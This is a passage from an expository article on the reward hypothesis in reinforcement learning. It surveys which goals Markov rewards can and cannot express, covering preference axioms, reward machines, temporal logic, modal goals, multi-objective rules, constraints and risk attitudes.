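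The theorem addresses one of the four things that translating a goal into reward could mean, namely whether reward can rank behaviour as the goal does. It has no bearing on whether an agent stores its goal as reward or wants reward. The algorithm is a step towards supplying the reward to a learner, but only if a person can answer questions about gambles and a sensor can recognise each step. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the form of a sentence and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they correspond to the same preferences.

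*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as "axiomatically settled", but Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute it, because their result is conditional on goals satisfying certain axioms. If even one genuine goal violates an axiom, Markov rewards cannot express all goals. A reward might still rank every policy correctly in a particular environment, if no policy there can produce the gambles over which the goal violates the axiom.

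### Earlier and later versions of the theorem

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asked whether rational preferences require a constant discount factor. He imagined an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. He assigned utilities of 50 to staying on the high path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 100 to staying on the low path, and he also assigned utilities to routes that descend.

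These preferences do not look irrational, but a reward that depends only on the agent's current path and its action cannot reproduce them if γ is always 0.9. The utilities of the descending routes determine the rewards for walking along the upper paths, and those rewards make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Pitis shows that this problem arises for every constant γ below 1.

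His solution lets the discount factor depend on the state and the action. He adds three axioms to versions of the classical four:

- The agent is indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour from where it starts.
- Its ranking of plans is the same just before and just after it commits to an action.
- The distant future matters less and less.

The discount factor can then exceed 1 at some steps, as long as rewards are discounted in the long run. Earlier economists had excluded this by assuming that any sequence of steps has limited utility, even one that repeats a single step forever. Pitis replies that many such sequences are impossible, so an agent needs no preferences about them. For example, a chess player can't move the same pawn to the same square on every turn.

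Pitis defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. He avoids ranking completed histories because a history does not show how the agent would have behaved if a risk had gone badly. However, people rarely have to choose between such pairs, and Pitis concedes that it is hard to find out which they prefer. Bowling and colleagues instead use gambles over histories, and each gamble includes the possible bad outcomes along with the good.

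Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also start from histories, but their histories run through the states of a particular environment. To the four classical axioms they add *memorylessness*, the condition that putting the same beginning in front of two gambles does not change which is better. This leads to the formula u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), where m(t) can be any positive number. The hiker who enjoys lunch more after a climb satisfies memorylessness, with m(b) = 1.2. An ordinary sum of rewards is therefore not always enough, even when the past is irrelevant to comparing futures, because the agent may also need the multiplier m.

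A plain sum requires a stronger axiom, *additivity*, which forces m to equal 1. An agent can then optimise each part of a history separately. An even stronger axiom covers goals where only the final state matters, as in chess or tennis but not figure skating. The utility of a history is then a score for its last state minus a score for its first. The goal of reaching a target state fits this description if the route doesn't matter.

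| Work | What the preferences rank | Added to the four classical axioms | Factor that multiplies later utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Pairs of a state and a policy | Three axioms about planning | Any positive number, with discounting in the long run |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Gambles over histories in one environment | Memorylessness | Any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Gambles over histories in one environment | Additivity | 1 |
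| Bowling and colleagues | Gambles over histories of observations and actions | Temporal γ-indifference | 0 to 1 |

Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to additivity when γ is always 1, and to memorylessness when γ can take any value from 0 upwards. Strictly, the second equivalence requires γ to be above 0. If γ is 0 at some step, everything that follows is equally good, so memorylessness would require indifference between all outcomes. The upper limit of 1 on γ comes from how they interpret "cumulative sum", and the four classical axioms don't require it. The hiker therefore satisfies those four axioms but has no matching reward.

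All of these results concern a complete ranking of behaviour, which is harder to reproduce than the best behaviour alone. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the goal of following one particular policy that depends only on the current state can always be expressed by a reward of +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. Pitis proves something similar for any preferences that satisfy his axioms and have an optimal policy. For each constant γ below 1, exactly one reward function correctly values both the best policy and each single-step departure from it. That reward function may still rank inferior policies in the wrong order, which matters in practice because a learner may never find the best policy.

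Later papers have changed individual axioms. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to a constant discount factor. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the continuity axiom, so the single reward becomes a list of rewards in order of priority, and the recursive formula stays the same. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers preferences that depend on the past. All three papers keep the completeness and transitivity axioms.

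Those two axioms do not even guarantee that a best policy exists, as *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) shows with a counterexample. The paper then gives a consistency condition that guarantees one without using a reward function.

### Incomparable values

Completeness, probably the most disputed of the five axioms, requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. A parole board may do neither when releasing a prisoner early would be merciful and keeping him for his full term would be just. Its hesitation is easy to confuse with indifference, but any small advantage would settle the matter if the board were indifferent. A diner who likes the soup and the salad equally, for example, would choose the soup if it came with free bread. Saving £10 on paperwork wouldn't settle the board's decision,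 so its preferences are incomplete.

Abel and colleagues argue that anyone who expresses a goal as a Markov reward has to deny that values can be incomparable or incommensurable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two values are incommensurable if no cardinal scale measures both, and two things are incomparable if no relation such as "better than" holds between them. Completeness alone excludes only incomparability, because someone could rank every pair of options without measuring them on a common scale. The scale comes from combining completeness with the other classical axioms, which provide the break-even probabilities.

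Abel and colleagues also cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can only be greater than a billiard ball in some respect, such as length or mass. This is less of a problem for the reward hypothesis than it seems, since a goal usually specifies the respect. If the goal is to prop a window open, the two are easy to compare. The parole board's case is harder because its goal includes both justice and mercy and doesn't specify how much of one is worth how much of the other.

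*Incomparability and Practical Reason* (Chang, 1997) argues that things that have value are never incomparable, and that there are more ways of comparing them than people commonly suppose. In Chang's view, two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Even if she is right, options that are on a par violate the completeness axiom, which allows only three verdicts on a pair of options: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good.

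Robert Aumann thought completeness was inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) developed an alternative to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not assume it. One of the theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) published a correction with stronger conditions. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) showed that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences if they satisfy the other standard axioms. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The parole board might have one function for justice and one for mercy. An option that is better in both respects would score higher on both functions, but early release would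 score higher on one and the full term on the other.

A designer could still weight justice and mercy equally and combine them into a single reward. This reward might never contradict the board's judgements, but it would add judgements that the board has not made. If the two options came out exactly equal, a machine trained on this reward might release the prisoner to save £10. By Bowling and colleagues' standard, such a reward does not express the board's goal, because it does not rank the options as the board does.

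A defender of completeness could reply that the board has a preference it hasn't yet discovered. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh distinguish incomplete preferences from complete ones that a person has only partly revealed. If additivity holds, preferences about histories from one starting state determine the preferences about all histories that can follow from it. But this inference can't produce a judgement that the board has never made. The board's eventual decision is also weak evidence of an undiscovered preference, because the board might decide the other way next month in an identical case without thinking that either decision was a mistake. If some goals are like this, the reward hypothesis is false as a claim about all goals, although a reward could still be a reasonable substitute for many of them.

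### The objection from human irrationality

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Philip Johnson-Laird found that people often deviate from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues argue that a theorem about rational preferences can still apply to human goals, because expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. Someone who leaves home late every morning may still have a consistent goal of arriving at work on time. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes people can express all their goals rationally.

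Pitis takes a similar position. He cites a review of human behaviour that found little empirical support for the standard model of discounting. He does not count this against discounting as a standard of rationality, because people have limited mental capacities and are bound to violate such standards.

This reply works well for mistakes, but less well for preferences that people endorse on reflection. Bowling and colleagues discuss a person who would rather receive $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who, after 100 days, would rather take the $100 at once than wait another day for $110. If both choices express one fixed ranking of histories, adding the same 100 days of waiting to both options has reversed their order, which violates the fifth axiom. If the person regards the change as a weakness, there may be a consistent goal behind it that a reward could express. If the person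 is content to value money in this way, there is no such goal, and no Markov reward matches what they want.

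## Goals that depend on history or on what could happen

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) look for goals that Markov reward can't express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only by choosing rewards. Their environment has finitely many states and a constant discount factor, and a policy assigns one action to each state.

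Alice can define the task by listing the acceptable policies, by ranking policies, or by ranking trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length. Her rankings may leave some pairs unranked. A ranking of trajectories can express a task such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point in under twenty. If Alice lists acceptable policies, she can require the reward to make all of them exactly optimal, or only to make each one better than every unacceptable policy.

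For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues prove that some instances have no matching Markov reward.

### Opposite actions

Suppose a robot guard drives back and forth between a front gate and a back gate. At each gate it has time to check either the lock or the camera. Its owner wants it to check one lock and one camera on every round trip, and doesn't mind which it checks at which gate. The good policies are therefore LC (lock at the front, camera at the back) and CL, while LL and CC are bad.

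Let f be the reward for a check at the front gate and b the reward for a check at the back gate. The robot starts at the front, and each round trip multiplies later rewards by γ², so:

V(LC) = (f_L + γb_C) / (1 − γ²)

V(CL) = (f_C + γb_L) / (1 − γ²)

V(LL) = (f_L + γb_L) / (1 − γ²)

V(CC) = (f_C + γb_C) / (1 − γ²)

The two good values contain each of the four rewards once, with the same weights as the two bad values. Therefore:

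V(LC) + V(CL) = V(LL) + V(CC)

If both good policies beat both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. For example, suppose the owner gives a reward of 1 for checking the front lock, 1 for checking the back camera and 0 for the other two checks, with γ at 0.9. In each round trip LC earns 1.9, but CL earns 0 and comes last, behind LL with 1 and CC with 0.9.

If the owner objects only to CC, then by the same equation no reward can make the other three policies exactly equal and CC worse. A reward of 1 for every lock check puts CC last but also ranks LL above the two mixed policies. This task therefore has a matching reward only under Alice's looser requirement.

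The difficulty would remain even if the guard could influence which gate comes next. Abel and colleagues report that no reward makes exactly the two good policies optimal, whatever the value of γ and however actions move an agent between the two states. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it picks. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a general rule that explains both cases. A Markov reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and every policy that chooses from those sets is optimal. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, so is turning from north to east halfway. By the same rule, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

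Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth axiom. After a lock check, a camera check is the better next step, and vice versa, so changing the first check reverses the ranking of the options for the second.

### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that either find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards:

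V = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

The weight ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Alice can calculate the weights from the policy and the environment, so only the rewards are unknown, and requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Given a list of acceptable policies, the algorithm requires them to have equal values and to beat the unacceptable ones by a margin ε. It searches for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε can't rise above 0, there is no suitable reward. This happens with the robot guard, because the weights for LC and CL add up to the same totals as the weights for LL and CC.

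The algorithm only has to check the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but only eight differ from any given acceptable policy in a single state. It is enough for the acceptable policies to beat their unacceptable neighbours, because any policy can reach an optimal one through single-state changes that never make it worse, and a path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through one of these neighbours.

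The algorithms run quickly if rewards can be any real numbers. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward matches her ranking of policies is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Alice also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues describe a task and two environments where each environment has a reward that works for the task, but no single reward works in both. The task is to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the other environment, the effects are swapped. The example assumes that rewards can depend only on the state. If they can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for each prescribed action works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for these richer rewards.

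To see how common the failures are, they generated 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each setting. Most lists had two policies and were for environments with four states and three actions. They varied six features, including the number of states, the discount factor and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, some lists had no matching reward. Failures were more common when all acceptable policies had to be exactly optimal, and when those policies were less alike. Skalse and Abate's rule explains the effect of similarity, because two policies that differ in several states usually have mixtures that are optimal whenever both policies are. The experiment shows that failures occur even in environments that weren't carefully constructed, but it doesn't estimate how many human goals fail, since people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random.

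Another experiment used a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, where the robot slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Two very cautious policies were acceptable. In both, when the robot was next to the fire, it steered at right angles to the safe route and relied on slipping to make progress. Abel and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm 50 times, each time for 250 episodes of 10 steps. With the reward their method designed, the algorithm quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The designed reward had an obvious advantage, because Alice had to know the acceptable policies to calculate it.

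### Situations that never arise

Abel and colleagues' second counterexample involves a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose a customs officer can work at an airport, where nobody offers bribes, or at a harbour, where smugglers do. Her employer wants her to stay at the airport and also to be someone who would refuse a bribe at the harbour. An officer who stays at the airport but would accept a bribe has the same experiences as one who stays there and would refuse, so every reward gives the two officers the same value from the start.

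Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies should rank equally, because they produce identical histories. The employer's preference therefore violates their assumption that goals rank histories, but none of the five axioms. They also object to defining goals by policies, because achieving a goal would then involve no more computation than carrying out the policy that defines it.

An employer who cares how the officer would act doesn't have to accept this, but a reward can often capture the concern in another way. If there is even a small chance that the officer will be transferred to the harbour, the two policies lead to different gambles over histories, and a penalty for taking bribes ranks them correctly. The same penalty works if the employer is choosing someone for several posts, some at harbours. Abel and colleagues also mention comparing policies from every state instead of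 only from the start. The officers then differ, because one does worse from the harbour. The robot guard's task still has no matching reward by either standard.

In the remaining case, an employer is certain that the officer will never see the harbour and still prefers the honest one. This preference is coherent, and people value honesty in friends whom nobody will ever tempt. It concerns the agent's character rather than what happens, and Bowling and colleagues exclude it by definition. Whether it counts against the reward hypothesis depends on whether "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" includes wanting an agent to be of a certain kind. Training a machine to satisfy this preference is also difficult in practice. A learner receives no reward in states it never visits, so its designer has to create the situation in training, for example in a simulator.

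### Adding memory

The robot guard's goal depends only on what the robot actually does, so a small change is enough. The designer adds the robot's last check to the state and sets a reward of 1 for each check that differs from it. With γ at 0.9, both good policies then earn:

0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9

Both bad policies earn 0. This is an example of *state augmentation*, which adds memory of the past to the state so that the reward on the latest step can depend on what happened earlier.

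A *reward machine* is a systematic way of doing this. It has a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them as the agent moves through the environment, and a rule that determines the reward in each. Suppose the parcel robot has to collect a parcel from the mail room and then deliver it to room 12, but it observes only its location. A reward for entering room 12 would also go to a robot that arrived without the parcel. A machine with three internal states solves the problem:

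| Internal state | Robot enters the mail room | Robot enters room 12 | Robot enters any other place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not collected | Change to "collected", reward 0 | No change, reward 0 | No change, reward 0 |
| Collected | No change, reward 0 | Change to "delivered", reward 1 | No change, reward 0 |
| Delivered | No change, reward 0 | No change, reward 0 | No change, reward 0 |

The learner treats each pair of a location and a machine state as one state of a larger environment. With a three-state machine, a building with 50 locations becomes an environment with 150 states, in which the reward is Markov. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that the learner can do this without knowing the building's probabilities in advance. It takes a step in the real building, sees where it is, and updates the machine.

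Suppose a hall lies between the mail room and room 12, and γ is 0.9. Once the robot has the parcel, the hall is worth 1, because the next step brings the reward. The mail room is worth 0.9, and the hall before collection is worth 0.81. The hall's value and the best direction from it both depend on whether the robot has the parcel, so a policy based on location alone cannot choose the best direction in both cases.

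The machine can need a lot of memory. If the robot has to collect ten parcels in any order, the machine needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, internal states to record which ones it has. With unlimited memory, the reward hypothesis holds trivially for any goal that obeys the four classical axioms. It is a more interesting claim when a small amount of memory is enough, as it is for the guard and the parcel robot.

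### Goals in temporal logic

Drawing a reward machine by hand is laborious for complicated tasks. Designers can instead write the goal in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language that engineers first used to specify how computer systems should behave. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, describe how it works. A formula starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the mail room". It combines them with "not", "and" and "or", and with four operators for time:

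- X: true at the next step.
- G: true at every step from now on.
- F: true now or at some later step.
- U: one statement stays true until another becomes true.

"G not wet" means that the robot never enters the wet corridor. "F (mail room and F room 12)" means that it eventually visits the mail room and then room 12. "F G up" means that a pendulum eventually swings upright and stays there. A computer can translate such a formula into an automaton similar to the table above, and a designer can then attach rewards to the automaton.

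A policy's score is the probability that its infinite history satisfies a formula. This equals the policy's expected utility if histories that satisfy the formula have utility 1 and all others have utility 0. These preferences therefore obey the classical axioms, and the difficulty comes from unlimited time.

Suppose the parcel only has to reach room 12 eventually. A lift takes the robot there at once with a probability of 90% and otherwise traps it for good. The robot can instead wait at a locked door, which somebody opens at any given step with a probability of 1%. Waiting is the better choice, since the door will open sooner or later. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ at 0.99, however, the lift is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth only:

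0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.50

If the designer raises γ to 0.999, waiting is worth 0.91 and becomes the better choice. But if the door opens with a probability of only 0.1% per step, the value of waiting falls back to 0.50. More generally, Alur and colleagues prove that for "eventually reach the goal", there are environments where no discounted reward picks out the right policies for all possible probabilities, even if the reward depends on the whole history. The same holds for "never enter the wet corridor".

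Maximising the long-run average reward solves this problem. Suppose a reward machine gives 0 at every step until the robot arrives and 1 afterwards. The long-run average is 1 if the robot ever arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of success. If the goal is to avoid something forever, the machine gives 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. The result about discounting is therefore an argument against discount factors below 1, rather than against reward.

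This method also fails for some goals. Suppose a robot has to inspect a boiler infinitely often. Under one plan, there is a 99% chance that it inspects the boiler at every step and a 1% chance that it never does. Under another, it inspects the boiler only once every million steps, but is certain to continue forever. The second plan is better for this goal because it is certain to achieve it. A machine with few internal states can't distinguish a very long gap from a robot that has stopped, so it rewards both or neither. Alur and colleagues prove that no single machine works for this goal in every environment. They leave open whether a designer could build a suitable machine for each environment from its states and actions alone. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title refers to an "optimality-preserving translation to average rewards" for temporal-logic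 goals. Such a translation would mean that the answer is yes.

### Learning with unlimited time

Even when a reward ranks policies correctly, an agent may be unable to learn from it reliably. Yang and colleagues asked which formulas let a learner find a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a limited amount of experience in any environment. The limit may depend on the environment's size and the required accuracy, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. They proved that this is possible only for formulas whose truth is certain after a fixed number of steps, such as "reach room 12 within 100 steps". This excludes formulas that require something to happen "eventually" or to hold "always".

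Suppose the robot has two identical buttons. Each press of one button opens the way to room 12 with probability p, and each press of the other traps the robot with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. Until something happens, the robot can only guess which button is which, and a wrong guess means certain failure instead of certain success. If p is 0.001, the chance that anything happens in 100 presses is under 10%. To be 90% sure of choosing correctly, the robot needs at least 16 presses if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and about 161,000 if p is 0.00001. The robot doesn't know p, so it can't tell when it has tried enough.

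With discounted reward, the same mistake would hardly matter. If γ is 0.9 and p is 0.001, even the right button has a value below 0.01, so a wrong guess loses almost nothing. Discounting makes a guarantee possible because it gives very little value to successes that take a long time.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on this problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. Designers can avoid the problem if they know the smallest probability in the environment or accept a guarantee that may be empty.

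The difficulty comes from the goal itself, so it is no reason to prefer logic over reward as a way to describe goals. It may also matter less in practice than the theorem suggests. A parcel that arrives after 300 years has arrived "eventually", but no customer would accept the delay. Once the customer adds a deadline, the goal has a matching reward and a learning algorithm can come with a guarantee.

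### Goals about what could happen

Some tasks depend on what is possible or impossible, and Skalse and Abate call these *modal*. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever returning. They represent a modal task by a reward that depends on the agent's state, its action and the environment's transition probabilities.

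For any one known environment, an ordinary reward can rank policies in the same way as a modal task. If the door of room 7 locks behind anyone who enters, the designer can penalise entering room 7. But if a locksmith fits a handle on the inside, the penalty becomes wrong even though the instruction hasn't changed. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward matches a modal task in every environment, unless the task's dependence on the environment makes no difference to the ranking. They consider a separate reward for each building unsatisfactory because the designer would have to work out in advance every place from which the robot can return, even though reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped.

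Adding memory doesn't let a reward express the instruction "always be able to get back to the start". Two buildings could differ only in whether the door of room 7 opens from the inside. In each, a robot enters room 7, puts down a parcel and stays there without trying the door. The two histories are identical, so any reward based on history is the same in both buildings. Yet only the robot that could open the door has obeyed the instruction. Linear temporal logic has the same limitation, since its formulas describe only what does happen. Branching-time logics can express the instruction because their formulas can include the condition that some possible future leads back to the start.

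Memory is still useful as evidence. A robot that tried the door yesterday has evidence of whether it opens, and Skalse and Abate outline a learning method that builds on this. Alongside its main task, the agent learns how well it could do if its only aim were to return to the start. The method multiplies the reward for the main task by a number that is 0 where return is impossible and rises towards 1 as return becomes easier. They expect the method to find the best policy in small environments, but they haven't implemented it. The method as described also needs care with negative rewards. If every stretch of corridor gives a reward of −1, multiplying by 0 removes the penalty, so the agent can get a higher total by becoming trapped.

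Goals that depend on what could happen can be useful in practice. For example, a designer who trains a robot in a simulator might tell it to avoid both danger and places from which it could quickly reach danger. The robot then has a margin of safety if the simulator is inaccurate.

Modal goals, like the employer's preference for an honest officer, are not preferences over what the agent experiences. They fit Bowling and colleagues' framework more easily as objective goals, for which an outside observer provides the reward. If the observer can see which doors have handles, the two visits to room 7 are different histories for the observer. Someone with the building's plans could therefore give the robot the right reward when it entered the room, even though the robot could not work out that reward from a perfect record of its own movements.

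## Goals with several ends, strict limits or an attitude to risk

People often want several things at once, and they don't always want to add them up. A ferry operator may put safety before any amount of revenue, and an investor may care about a profit's uncertainty as well as its average size. There is a dispute over whether several rewards are more general than one, and the answer depends on the rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate worked out which rules a single Markov reward can express.

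### Why only weighted sums work

Suppose an agent receives several rewards, and let J₁, J₂ and so on be a policy's expected discounted total of each. A rule then ranks all policies by these totals. Skalse and Abate ask when one Markov reward, with the same discount factor, ranks all the policies in the same order. They prove that if any reward does, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too:

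R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

This is because every expected total is a linear function of the weights ρ(s, a), which measure how often a policy takes each action in each state. If a change in the weights leaves J₁, J₂ and the rest the same, it doesn't affect how the rule ranks the policy, so the single reward's total must also stay the same. Because that total is linear in the weights, it must be a weighted sum of J₁, J₂ and the rest, apart from a constant.

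The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about societies in 1955. If a society and its members all maximise expected utility, and the society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then its utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

Many reasonable rules aren't weighted sums. Suppose a water truck serves two villages. If it always drives east, the villages' expected totals are 4 and 0. If it always drives west, they are 0 and 4. If the driver tosses a coin before each trip, they are 2 and 2. A water company that judges policies by the worse-off village prefers the coin, because the lower total is 2 instead of 0. A weighted sum gives the coin 2w₁ + 2w₂, which is halfway between 4w₁ for always driving east and 4w₂ for always driving west, so it can't rank the coin above both.

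Skalse and Abate show that a single reward also can't express strict priority between objectives, maximising the number of objectives that reach a target, or maximising one total while keeping another at or above a minimum. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as when one village gets less water whatever the truck does.

In all these cases, the rule applies to averages. If the driver tossed the coin only once and then drove to the same village forever, the expected totals would still be 2 and 2, although one village would get nothing. A company that objects to this could score each history by the lower of its two totals and then average the scores. This score is an ordinary utility function on histories, so it satisfies the four classical axioms, and remembering the two running totals is enough to turn it into a reward.

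A goal without a matching reward may still be learnable. Skalse and Abate suggest that if a smooth formula turns the expected totals into a score, a learner could estimate how small changes to its policy would affect the score and adjust the policy accordingly. They propose a smoothed version of the worst-off rule for this purpose.

### Strict priority

Suppose a ferry operator wants to minimise the chance of a sinking, and considers revenue only when two plans are equally safe. If cancelling a trip costs £1,000 and removes a one-in-a-million chance of sinking, a single reward leads to the right decision only if the penalty for sinking exceeds £1 billion. If the chance is one in a billion, the penalty must exceed £1 trillion, and no finite penalty is large enough for every case.

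This goal violates continuity, because no gain in revenue can make up for even a tiny increase in the chance of sinking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* represents such goals with pairs of numbers. A history with a sinking has the utility (−1, 0), and a safe history has (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. For a gamble, the first number is minus the probability of a sinking. The operator compares the first numbers of two plans, and looks at the second numbers only if the first are equal.

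These pairs don't add up like ordinary rewards. Suppose the ferry earns 5 on its first crossing. On the second, it sinks with a probability of 10% and otherwise earns 10. Without discounting, the second crossing alone is worth (−0.1, 9), and the two together are worth:

(−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 9) = (−0.1, 13.5)

An ordinary sum of expected earnings would be 14. The two figures differ because all sinkings are equally bad, so a sinking cancels the 5 the ferry has already earned.

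A single reward can still often produce the right behaviour. A known environment with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. The smallest nonzero difference in risk between these policies is therefore a fixed positive number, and a large enough penalty for risk makes the right policy optimal. The reward still ranks some policies wrongly, because policies that choose actions at random can differ in risk by arbitrarily small amounts.

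### Limits on an average

Engineers often maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a delivery firm wants the highest expected profit, r₁, as long as its expected carbon balance, r₂, is at least 0. It has three options:

| Option | Profit r₁ | Carbon balance r₂ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |

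The firm prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip gives it C on tails, and either A or B on heads. The expected results are:

½A + ½C = (0.5, 0.5)

½B + ½C = (1.5, 0)

Both gambles are within the limit, and the one with B has the higher profit. Mixing each option with C reverses the firm's preference, which violates independence.

The firm's preferences over the same options also violate continuity. The firm prefers A to C and C to B, so continuity requires some gamble between A and B to be exactly as good as C. No such gamble exists, because any chance of B makes the expected carbon balance negative and the gamble worse than C. With no chance of B, the firm just gets A, which is better than C.

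A weighted sum doesn't solve the problem. If the firm can choose only between B and C, its best policy is to choose each half the time. The reward r₁ + 1.5r₂ gives both options a score of 1.5, so that policy is optimal under this reward, but so is choosing B every time. Any other weight makes either B or C the only best choice.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* contrasts goals that set strict priorities with goals that limit an average. If all rewards are discounted and the environment is finite, a goal with strict priorities always has a policy that is best from every starting state and needs no memory or randomness. A goal with a limit on an average may have no such policy.

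### Attitudes to risk

A cautious investor might judge a plan by its average profit minus a penalty for *variance*, the average squared distance from that average. Bowling and colleagues describe a simple task in which a goal like this requires memory. A coin pays the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then picks another 0 or 1. If the penalty is 4 times the variance, the scores are:

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Mean − 4 × variance |
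|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the opposite of the coin's payment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always pick 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always pick 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Pick the same as the coin's payment | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

An agent that can't remember the coin's payment can do no better than always picking 1, even if it can choose at random. Adding the payment to the state solves this, because with a reward of 1 for picking the opposite number, the policy that best meets the goal also maximises reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their fifth axiom and recommend this kind of fix.

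Memory reproduces the best policy but not the whole ranking. Consider agents that pick 1 whenever the coin pays 0, and pick 1 with probability q when it pays 1. Their score is:

1 − 1.5q + q²

The score is 1 if q is 0, about 0.44 if q is 0.75, and 0.5 if q is 1. With any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, the expected total is linear in q, so the agent with q = 0.75 would rank between the other two. But it ranks last under the investor's goal. A penalty for variance therefore violates independence as well as the fifth axiom.

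Another way to model caution is to apply a *concave* function, one whose curve gets flatter, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate compare a guaranteed 5 with a coin flip between 11 and 0. The coin flip has the higher average, 5.5, but if utility is the square root of the total, its average utility is only 1.66, compared with 2.24 for the guaranteed 5.

The better choice depends on how much the agent already has. With 100 in hand, the guaranteed 5 gives a utility of 10.25 and the coin flip gives 10.27, so the coin flip is now slightly better. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a goal across all conceivable histories if γ is at least 0.5. When two Markov rewards rank all histories in the same order, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A designer therefore can't replace a reward with another whose return is the square root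 or logarithm of the original return.

Adding memory solves this problem completely, because the goal is an average of utilities and so satisfies independence. The designer adds the running total to the state, and this is the only number the agent needs to remember, however long its history is. The reward for each step is the rise in the square root of the total. Going from 0 to 5 then gives a reward of about 2.24, and going from 100 to 105 gives about 0.25.

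*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* calls this number the *stock*. With discounting, the agent adds each reward to its stock and divides the result by γ, which keeps the stock on the same scale as the rewards still to come. If γ is 0.9, a first reward of 9 becomes a stock of 10. The paper shows that planning with the stock works for any utility function of the total in tasks with a fixed maximum length and no discounting. With discounting, the method also requires that multiplying all totals by γ never reverses a preference between gambles. This condition holds for the square root but not for the goal of getting a total above 10.

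In tasks without a time limit, an agent can also put off its reward forever. Suppose an agent only wants its total to be above 0, and at each step it can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. Each wait multiplies the discounted reward by 0.9, so the reward stays above 0 however long the agent waits. At every step, waiting therefore looks as good as taking the reward, as long as the agent takes it later. An agent that always breaks this tie by waiting never collects anything.

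The stock can also express goals that specify an amount. To make an agent collect exactly three apples, a designer can start its stock at −3 and penalise the distance between the final stock and 0. Starting at −2 makes the same agent collect two. The researchers used this method to train a single agent to reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong.

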